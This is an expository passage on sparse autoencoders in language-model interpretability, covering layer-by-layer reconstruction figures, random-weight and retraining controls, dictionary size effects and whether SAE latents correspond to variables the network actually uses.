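The most detailed figures come from a small model. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of the first five layers of Pythia-70m, which has six. Every SAE had 32,768 latents and kept the 32 largest for each token, so the layers are directly comparable. The last column gives the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector:

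| Layer (counting from 0) | Variance explained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 89.8% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 86.4% | 0.37 |

Thirty-two directions capture roughly the same share of the variance at each depth, with somewhat more at layer 0 and somewhat less at layer 4. Prediction loss differs more between layers. The reconstruction at layer 2 misses about one and a half times as much variance as the one at layer 0, but it raises the loss three times as much. A rise of 0.54 multiplies perplexity by about 1.7, which is a lot when only a tenth of the variance is missing. Lawson and colleagues left the last layer out of this comparison because its output represents only the predicted next token, and they expected it to have a very different structure.

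The 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B has a similar dip. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output recover most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1, markedly less in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually more through layer 27. The SAEs still explain a substantial share of the variance in every layer, except on the attention output of layer 2 with the wider dictionary. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly. The dip occurs at about the same layer numbers as in Pythia-70m, but those layers are halfway through Pythia-70m and near the start of Qwen3-1.7B.

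Lieberum and colleagues plotted the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy at evenly spaced layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They describe the trade-off as consistent, changing smoothly with depth.

#### Differences between sites

Results also depend on the site within a layer, and this effect differs between suites of SAEs. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, SAEs on the residual stream harmed predictions more than SAEs with the same number of active latents on the attention or MLP output. The share of unexplained variance was about the same at all three sites.

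Lieberum and colleagues think this is because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass on, whereas each attention or MLP output is only a small addition to it. Suppose an MLP's output is a tenth as long as the stream, and an SAE at either site misses 9% of the variance. The typical error is then 30% of the original vector's length. Replacing the stream with its reconstruction therefore changes the input to later layers by 30%, while replacing the MLP output changes it by only 3%.

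In Qwen3, however, attention outputs were the hardest to replace without harming predictions. The two suites use attention outputs from slightly different points, Gemma Scope before the matrix that combines the heads and the Qwen3 suite after it. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP outputs of the middle layers had notably low explained variance, yet replacing them did less harm than replacing attention outputs. Ranking layers or sites by explained variance can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by effect on the model.

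### What latents respond to at different depths

Lawson and colleagues expect vectors in early layers to represent mostly the current token and its position, and those in later layers to represent more complex properties of the surrounding text. One of their tests shows that the dictionaries change considerably between layers. The SAE they trained on layer 0 of Pythia-70m explained 93% of the variance at layer 0, 62% at layer 1 and 32% at layer 4. The SAE for layer 4 explained only about 14% of the variance at layer 0.

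In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error rises sharply over the first few tokens of a text at every site. It keeps rising until about token 100 for attention outputs, but for MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention has more to represent when more text precedes a token, while much of what MLPs do is local, such as recognising short word sequences.

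Latents for properties of a whole exchange can occur well into a network. In the Qwen3 suite, the researchers looked for a latent connected with refusing a request, and used one in layer 18 of the 1.7B model and one in layer 19 of the 4B model. No single input token indicates that a refusal is coming. When choosing the layer, they excluded the last fifth of the network, where a direction might only suppress words typical of refusals.

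Chopra compared the SAE latents of Gemma 3 1B before and after further training on a logical reasoning task. The cosine similarity between the old and new latents was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22, out of 26 layers. The raw vectors had also changed most at layer 22, where their similarity was 0.96. This is an angle of about 16 degrees, compared with about 56 degrees for the latents, so a fairly small change in a layer's vectors can produce a large change in its latents. The larger change at layer 22 therefore might not mean that late latents are more closely tied to the task.

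These findings fit a progression from tokens to context to output, but they don't show that latents are equally nameable at all depths.

### One dictionary for all layers

Each block adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so one might expect a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Lawson and colleagues tested this by training a single multi-layer SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. On Pythia-70m, it explained at most two percentage points less variance than separate SAEs for each layer, although it had only as many latents as one of them.

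They then used the variance of the layer number to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across layers. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 7 for another. The variance is zero for each token separately, but 4 for both together. A latent can therefore have a high variance over many tokens even if it is active at only one layer for each token.

Real latents behaved much like this. Over ten million tokens, the spread of an average latent was 54–88% of the spread for all latents combined, depending on the model (the models included Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2). For a single token, a latent's spread was about 1–10% of its spread over many tokens. In larger models, the vectors of neighbouring layers were more alike and latents were active at more layers.

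A feature often doesn't belong to one particular layer. The same direction can be useful at several depths, and the depth at which it becomes active depends on the token. It is less clear why latents don't stay active from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues point to drift in the model's representations between layers. They checked whether the SAE had learned a slightly different copy of each latent for every layer, but found few pairs of latents with nearly the same direction. When they translated each layer into the final layer's coordinates, activity for a single token spread across somewhat more layers, but the overall result didn't change.

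The SAE's limit of 32 active latents may also contribute. Vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth, so a feature that one layer adds and later layers don't change makes up a shrinking share of the vector. It can fall outside the 32 largest latents even though it is still present. The same limit left 8–11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, but 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, so 32 directions are probably too few for the larger models.

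### Accuracy and overlap in language and image models

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the decomposition is unique. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured both reconstruction and uniqueness for neurons and latents. Their measure of reconstruction is fidelity, the share of variance explained (R²). Their measure of uniqueness is stability, which is how nearly a dictionary meets the condition μ < 1 / (2K − 1). Meeting this condition guarantees a unique decomposition. Here μ is the largest overlap between directions, and K is the number of directions active at once.

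Hu and colleagues relax this condition by ignoring the extremes. They test it using the q-quantile of overlap across pairs and the q-quantile of the number of active directions across inputs. Stability is the highest q at which the condition holds. They also measure overlap in coordinates adjusted to the shape of the dictionary.

For example, suppose 90% of inputs use at most 40 directions and 90% of pairs overlap by at most 0.01. The condition holds, because it requires an overlap below 1/79, or about 0.013. Suppose also that 99% of inputs use at most 60 directions and 99% of pairs overlap by at most 0.02. The condition now fails, because the overlap would have to be below 1/119, or about 0.008. Stability is therefore between 0.9 and 0.99. Despite its name, stability doesn't measure whether two training runs find the same directions.

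#### Neurons and existing latents

Hu and colleagues first tested neurons and latents from existing SAEs (Gemma Scope and Llama Scope) across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons had high fidelity but low stability, while the SAE latents were more stable but less faithful. The neurons' fidelity is automatically high because an MLP's output is by definition a weighted sum of its neurons' output directions. Almost no neuron activations in these models are exactly zero, so K, the number of active neurons, is close to the total. With 10,000 active neurons, the stability condition would require overlaps between directions below 0.00005. The low stability may therefore result more from counting tiny activations than from what the neurons represent.

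#### Newly trained SAEs

They then trained new SAEs of several designs. The best was a version of the JumpReLU SAE with two thresholds per latent, which also allows negative strengths. For the language models they used MLP outputs at six depths, spread evenly from the first layer to near the last. They also tested two diffusion models, which create images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

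| Model | Where they measured | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Six layers | 97.3% ± 1.4 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Six layers | 96.8% ± 1.9 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Six layers | 95.7% ± 2.1 | 99.4% ± 0.6 |
| Olmo-Hybrid 7B | Six layers | 96.6% ± 1.7 | 98.6% ± 1.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein 9B | Three layers at two steps | 96.0% ± 2.4 | 98.5% ± 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One site at three times | 85.5% ± 21.2 | 98.5% ± 4.1 |

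For the language models, the intervals reflect how much the six layers differ. They are narrow, and no layer stands out as one where the method fails. On the same Wikipedia text, the 16,000-latent SAEs of Gemma Scope reached only 72% ± 13 for Gemma 2 2B, which implies large differences between layers. A much wider SAE of the same JumpReLU type, trained on that text, reached 95% ± 2, so much of the difference between layers came from the SAE and its training data.

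The effect of activation size can also be mistaken for an effect of depth. When Hu and colleagues trained on unscaled activations from Gemma 2 2B, training was stable in the early layers but increasingly unstable in deeper ones. Rescaling the activations fixed the problem.

The diffusion results are less useful for deciding whether features need a bottleneck, because both image models work on pictures that a separate autoencoder has already compressed. The site in Stable Diffusion is also the middle block, where the network's image grid is smallest. If narrowness produced clean sparse features, this would be a good place to find them. Fidelity was lowest there, but three measurements with such a wide interval don't allow a firm conclusion.

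#### More latents than examples

These figures may make the SAEs look better than they are, because the dictionaries are very large for the amount of data. Each new SAE for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 latents and 300,000 training vectors. In another experiment on every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, average fidelity and stability were both above 99%, but the researchers had chosen the dictionary size to reach those levels. For Gemma 2 2B, this took about 147,000 latents, with only about 123,000 vectors from each layer. An SAE with more latents than examples could nearly give each example its own latent.

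The latents from this experiment were also much narrower than ordinary concepts. Hu and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts have labelled words with basic units of meaning, such as "capital" or "bacteria". In Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for a unit of meaning averaged 69% precision but only 23% recall. Recovering the whole group of words took a combination of, on average, 62 latents from various layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that networks build human concepts out of finer components, but an SAE that had partly memorised its examples would produce much the same pattern.

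A stability of 99.8% doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition. With 221,000 latents there are about 24 billion pairs, so the measure excludes 0.2% of them, or about 50 million, and any of these could overlap heavily. Still, latents seem to have clearer meanings when stability is higher. Raters examined ten latents for each SAE and layer, and scored each latent by the share of its activating inputs that had something in common. Averaged over layers, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with stability across 40 combinations of model, data and SAE design.

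### What a sparse sum leaves out

Part of the reconstruction error probably comes from ordinary features that the dictionary has no room for. Lieberum and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. The error also depends on the text. Gemma Scope's SAEs did best on mathematics exercises and worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, and the researchers suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Errors of this kind are weak evidence about whether the layer itself is sparse. It is still unknown how much of the remaining error would persist with any sparse dictionary.

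#### Latents that are almost always on

Some latents in sparse codes aren't sparse. Lieberum and colleagues measured how often latents fired in SAEs of increasing width at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Most latents fired less often in wider SAEs, but a cluster with extremely high firing rates remained. TopK SAEs also have such latents, but SAEs with a separate gate for each latent don't seem to, so their presence depends partly on the SAE design.

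Some of these latents may not be errors, because a latent should be active on nearly every token if it tracks a property that most tokens have, such as being part of an English text, or one that always has some value, such as a token's position in the text. The rest of the sum can still be just as sparse. If five of 50 active latents are always on, the other 45 can still change from token to token. A test of a description of an always-on latent has to check whether it predicts how strongly the latent is active, because guessing that the latent is on would be right for nearly every token.

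#### Circles and curves

Some features don't fit on a single direction at all. Lieberum and colleagues list among their open problems how SAEs could efficiently capture the circular features that Engels and colleagues found in language models, such as the days of the week. Place seven days evenly around a circle, and each is about 51 degrees from the next:

day k = (cos(51.4° × k), sin(51.4° × k)), for k = 0 to 6

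No single direction in this plane encodes the day of the week by its strength. An SAE can still rebuild each point with one active latent if it has a separate latent for each day. All seven latents would be easy to name and would fire sparsely, but the fact that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday would be in the angles between the dictionary directions, not in the activations. On the circle, moving three days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day, whereas separate latents would need seven rules. Neighbouring days also have an overlap of 0.62, which is far too high to meet the uniqueness condition when two directions are active.

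A quantity such as the number of characters since the last line break could cause a similar problem. If a layer stores the count along a straight line, one latent can represent it by activating more strongly as the count grows. But on a line of length 1, neighbouring counts from 0 to 100 are only 0.01 apart. A curve that winds through several dimensions can be much longer within a region of the same width, so neighbouring counts are easier to tell apart. An SAE would need several latents to cover the curve, perhaps one for counts in the thirties and another for the forties. An SAE with more latents would divide the same curve into smaller ranges, so we couldn't infer the number of features in the layer from the number of latents.

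One reply is that circles and curves of this kind are multidimensional features. An activation vector can still be a sum of a few parts if some of the parts are points in a plane rather than multiples of a fixed direction. Lieberum and colleagues similarly distinguish features that occupy a small linear subspace, as these circles do, from truly nonlinear ones, which they regard as an open question.

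#### Whether the exceptions cluster by depth

There is some evidence from Pythia-70m and Qwen3-1.7B that reconstruction error does the most damage a few layers in. The firing rates from Gemma 2 9B cover a single layer, so they can't show whether always-on latents are more common in early or late layers. Circular features need not be tied to one depth. The embeddings of "Monday" to "Sunday" could form a circle before the first block, but the model can place "two days after Monday" on that circle only after attention has combined the words.

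## Whether the sparsity belongs to the network or to the fitted autoencoder

When an SAE rebuilds a layer's vectors from a few latents that have good descriptions, it is natural to conclude that the trained network has sparse, nameable features at that layer. This conclusion depends on four further assumptions:

- The same procedure would fail on a network that had learned nothing.
- An SAE would do clearly worse if part of it stayed random.
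- A second SAE fitted to the same layer would find the same latents.
- The latents correspond to variables that the network itself works with.

Average description scores alone can't settle whether the sparsity belongs to the network or to the autoencoder, because in large models they are about as high when the network's weights are random. Sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and random networks do differ in how closely their latents are tied to single tokens, and in how many latents reappear when the autoencoder is retrained.

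### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted SAEs to the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Re-randomized with embeddings: random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained values in each weight matrix.
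- Re-randomized without embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its trained tables for turning tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions.
- Step 0: the model as it was before its first training step.
- Noise input: the trained model, but every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs, so no token has a consistent representation.

The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. Llama 3.1 70B generated descriptions of 100 latents per SAE and scored them by fuzzing. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

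In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers. The noise-input version stayed near chance, so not every set of vectors scores high. In explained variance, the randomized versions were also much closer to the trained model than to the noise-input version. In Pythia-70m, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained model, but this gap narrowed as the models got larger.

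The clearest difference was in how many different tokens activate a latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activity is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth.

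A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description would be evidence of something learned. High entropy alone isn't evidence of features, because the noise-input version had high entropy at every layer and useless descriptions. An average score doesn't show how many such latents a layer has.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier comparisons found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the results for small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. The data may explain this second result.

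### Sparsity that is already in the data

Text is extremely sparse before any network processes it, because each position contains exactly one of about 50,000 tokens. If a network assigns a random vector to each token, a dictionary with one direction per token can reconstruct the input to the first block with a single active latent. Each latent can then be named exactly by its token, although the network has learned nothing. The token's vector also remains part of the residual stream in later layers.

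This may also help explain why the gap in scores closes in larger models. The stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so its SAEs have about 262,000 latents, five times the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Those for Pythia-70m have about 33,000, too few to give every token its own. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe. On Pythia-160M, however, their results held up when they varied the number of latents from 16 to 128 times the width of the stream, so dictionary size may not be the main reason.

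They consider two ways in which a random network could end up with sparse activations. One is that it preserves the sparsity of its input. Let the input be x = Dz, where z contains a few nonzero strengths and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths z are the same, so they are just as sparse. The argument isn't exact for a layer with a nonlinearity, but in a small example, Heap and colleagues squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a random MLP, and the output still appeared to have the same kind of structure.

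The other possibility is that random layers create sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to the inputs and outputs of a random two-layer MLP, using both artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise. At the input, the SAEs needed much less latent activity to explain the same share of variance in the sparse data than in the noise. At the output, the difference was much smaller, so the MLP had made even the noise look fairly sparse. Word vectors also became easier to decompose sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Both mechanisms therefore seem possible, and Heap and colleagues leave open which one matters more in transformers.

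In chess, unlike in language, useful concepts need not be rare. A fork, where one piece attacks two others, can come up in many positions, and no single move in the record of a game marks it. An autoencoder fitted to a random network that merely preserves the sparsity of its input would be unlikely to have a latent for forks. If this is right, random networks should do best on properties visible in single tokens, and comparisons between trained and random networks should concentrate on properties that depend on several tokens.

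### Autoencoders that miss the true features

Good scores may also come from the SAE itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each data point was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The researchers trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent's direction came close to it.

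In one version, all features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch of inputs rather than per input, had latents that closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct well while missing nearly all the rare ones.

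Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on K, the number of latents active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The advantage may be sensitive to K. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% as K rose from 20 to 50.

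The artificial data are also more crowded than the activations of a typical language model, with one active direction for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 14 in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to Gemma 2 2B. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the overlap condition for a unique decomposition can't hold for more than five active directions. Still, TopK found nearly all the features in the first version, so the data contained enough information to recover them. The other autoencoder types failed even with the right settings, which are unknown for a real layer.

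### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had random components:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but their cosine similarity to the starting values has to stay at 0.8 or above.
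- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which inputs excite each latent, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at two of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. The probing score measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a labelled property, such as a text's language or topic, and guessing would score 0.50.

| SAE | Variance explained, layer 12 | Probing, layer 12 | Variance explained, layer 19 | Probing, layer 19 |
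|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues report summary description scores, measured as detection accuracy on balanced examples, of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

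The probing results support this conclusion fairly well. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some latent is likely to track almost any common property by chance. But fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 statistical comparisons and were significantly better at probing in 21, so the baselines more often come close to trained SAEs than match them.

The description scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the near-match is for the soft-frozen decoder. A description predicts when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and this version trains the encoder fully. The decoder isn't very random either, because its latents can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random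 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether nameable firing patterns can arise without learning in the SAE, and its latents did much worse. Only about 30% had a description score above 0.7, while fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90. The firing patterns of this 30% needn't be artefacts of the SAE. Each latent fires when an activation vector lies far enough along a random direction, and if the network gives similar inputs nearby vectors, the inputs that pass the threshold may well have something in common. The pattern would then come from how the network arranges its vectors, but not from a feature in that direction.

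Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and completely random SAEs on four layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did. Many trained latents in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous, so the advantage of a trained SAE over a random one may depend on the layer.

### Training the autoencoder again

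If latents are features of the network, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

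Some of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One, with a description score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest latent in the other SAE responded to word fragments. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. A single SAE therefore misses many nameable latents that another run would find.

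*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reported a more favourable result with 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. These SAEs had half as many latents as those for Pythia-160M, and a match required only similar decoder directions, which probably explains part of the difference.

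How many latents recur also depends on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The SAE type that recovered the most features in the artificial test is the least stable here. The ReLU SAE is the most stable, but it explains less of the variance. More training made TopK more stable, but about 8% of its latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

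#### What differs between the runs

The unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's code and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing unstable latents did much less harm than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

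Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of the activation space. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well. The same ambiguity could arise in a language model that represents the days of the week as a circle.

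In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run spanned a similar subspace to those from another. But this subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap a good deal. The similarity is therefore only moderate evidence that the runs recover the same underlying structure.

Stability does separate trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but the latents could still get high description scores. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek (2026) similarly found that, for Pythia-70m, a small penalty on the SAE's weights increased the share of latents common to three runs but hardly changed average description scores.

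#### Stability at different depths

In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, latents generally become more stable in later layers, but some Pythia models don't follow this trend. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia-160M, and less overlap in the early and final layers. The first layers are usually the easiest to reconstruct, so a layer can be easy to reconstruct and still have a poorly determined dictionary.

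Similar latents in neighbouring layers can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Some of the apparent similarity between layers may therefore come from the shared seed.

### Larger dictionaries and other data

Dictionary size also changes the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2. Some latents in the larger SAEs captured information that the smaller SAEs had missed, while others captured much the same information as latents in the smaller SAEs. Some of these overlapping latents each resembled two or more latents in a smaller SAE.

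Sparsity penalties encourage sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to learn latents that combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction of length one. A small SAE can use six latents, and a blue square then activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations. A blue square then activates only one latent, at strength 1.41, so the penalty is lower although the reconstruction is the same. All nine latents are nameable, but the network represents only six features.

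Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that simply making SAEs larger is unlikely to lead to one correct set of units.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if vectors are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, then under some conditions larger SAEs will recover more of that set, starting with the most common directions. They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with a median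 of 1% for principal components, which depend heavily on the data.

Their theory also predicts that a general latent that splits into specific ones should return in a still larger SAE. They found some examples, such as a latent for words beginning with "a", which got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed more active latents, so setting that limit too low may cause some of the splitting. These experiments used the models' final output vectors, so the results may not carry over to intermediate layers.

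The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%. Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so training can look finished while most of the latents are still changing.

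Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge on the same latents as their training data grows, provided that there is only one best dictionary and certain other conditions hold. If several dictionaries are equally good for a layer, more data can't guarantee that SAEs will agree. Nelson and colleagues argue that even with a unique dictionary, the usual encoder, which is close to linear, may be too simple to compute the sparse codes for which uniqueness proofs exist.

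### The giraffe problem

A latent could be stable, nameable and absent from random networks, and still not be a variable the network uses. For example, the first half of a network that draws animals on request might convert each request into about fifty variables, such as height, furriness and tail length. The second half might then draw the animal using only these variables. Such a network has no variable for "giraffe", and nothing in it depends on whether the animal is a giraffe.

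An SAE fitted to the second half could still find a giraffe latent. Suppose that on just two of the variables, height and furriness, a giraffe is (5, 1) and a bear is (2, 4). A dictionary with one direction per animal reconstructs each vector with a single active latent, while a dictionary of the network's own variables would need two, or fifty in the full version. The sparsity penalty favours the animal directions, so the analyst gets latents that are easy to name. A larger dictionary might add separate latents for fat and thin giraffes.

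The difference appears with animals nobody has requested before. If an experimenter sets the variables to (5, 4), the network draws something tall and furry. The SAE has no latent for it and would rebuild the vector as 0.67 of a giraffe plus 0.83 of a bear. That sum is numerically correct but doesn't explain how the network makes the drawing.

A random-weights control wouldn't expose the problem, because a random network doesn't compute height or furriness from a request. A second training run wouldn't expose it either, because the giraffe latent would probably come back as long as the data contained the same giraffes. The sparsity in this example comes from the limited number of animals in the data, which the network has compressed into variables that are all active at once.

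One reply is that variables that are dense within a task are still sparse over all text, because language models do thousands of different things. Variables for drawing animals, for example, would be inactive while the model conjugates Latin verbs. The dictionary's limited size also counts against latents for individual cases, such as giraffes. If a model has 300 tasks with 50 variables each, 15,000 latents can represent all the variables, but representing a thousand individual cases per task would take 300,000. An SAE with 16,000 latents would therefore have to represent most tasks by their variables.

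This reply is reasonable for small dictionaries but weaker for large ones. OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 has 16 million latents, enough to devote many to special cases. The blue squares and the Einstein latent suggest that SAEs do use extra latents this way, at least when only a few can activate per input.

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't rule out giraffe latents either. It assumes that the strengths of the true features vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices can contain them all. A thousand fixed animals violate this assumption because they lie on only a thousand lines. If height and furriness varied continuously and independently, no finite set of animal latents could reproduce every vector using one latent per vector. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the more general question of what the best dictionary looks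 like when the data don't come from sparse factors.

### Controls for the giraffe problem

The theorem's assumption suggests changing the data as a control. An analyst could refit the SAE on requests that combine the attributes freely, such as short furry giraffes and tall bald bears, and try several limits on the number of active latents. If the network computes with height and furriness, latents for these attributes should replace the animal latents once the SAE can activate enough of them. If the network has a variable for giraffes, a giraffe latent should remain and respond to all the unusual giraffes.

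Another control is to examine the weights of later layers. In the example, a neuron that reads height would have a simple connection to a height latent but would connect to every animal latent in proportion to that animal's height. Many such small connections would suggest that the dictionary has the wrong units. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) analyses latents through their direct interactions with the model's weights, without using any text, and then removes latents to check the predicted effects. Setting the variables to new combinations and observing the output would be a more direct test. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use it to compute its answer.

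These controls may not single out one dictionary. Some parts of a language model might look up facts about elephants, while others use an animal's size to work out whether it fits through a door. The elephant direction could then be a particular mixture of the attribute directions, and the network would use both kinds of variable. The activation vector would equal the sum of the attribute contributions and also the elephant direction at full strength, so adding both together would give twice the vector. No single dictionary, however sparse, could then have all of the network's variables as its strengths.

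## Whether networks compute with few features at a time

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and roughly 200 of them are enough for it to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" almost as it normally does. This is good evidence that ordinary networks have sparse circuits. But each circuit covers one narrow behaviour, and predicting ordinary text seems to take far more neurons.

### Present but unused

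A layer can contain a feature that has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer's activation vector is (a, b), where a tracks whether the subject is plural and b tracks whether the text is in capitals, and the rest of the network computes 2a. Both features are easy to read from the vector, and an SAE might have an accurately described latent for each, but changing b doesn't change the output. This can easily happen in a transformer, because information that only an early layer used may still be in the residual stream many layers later.

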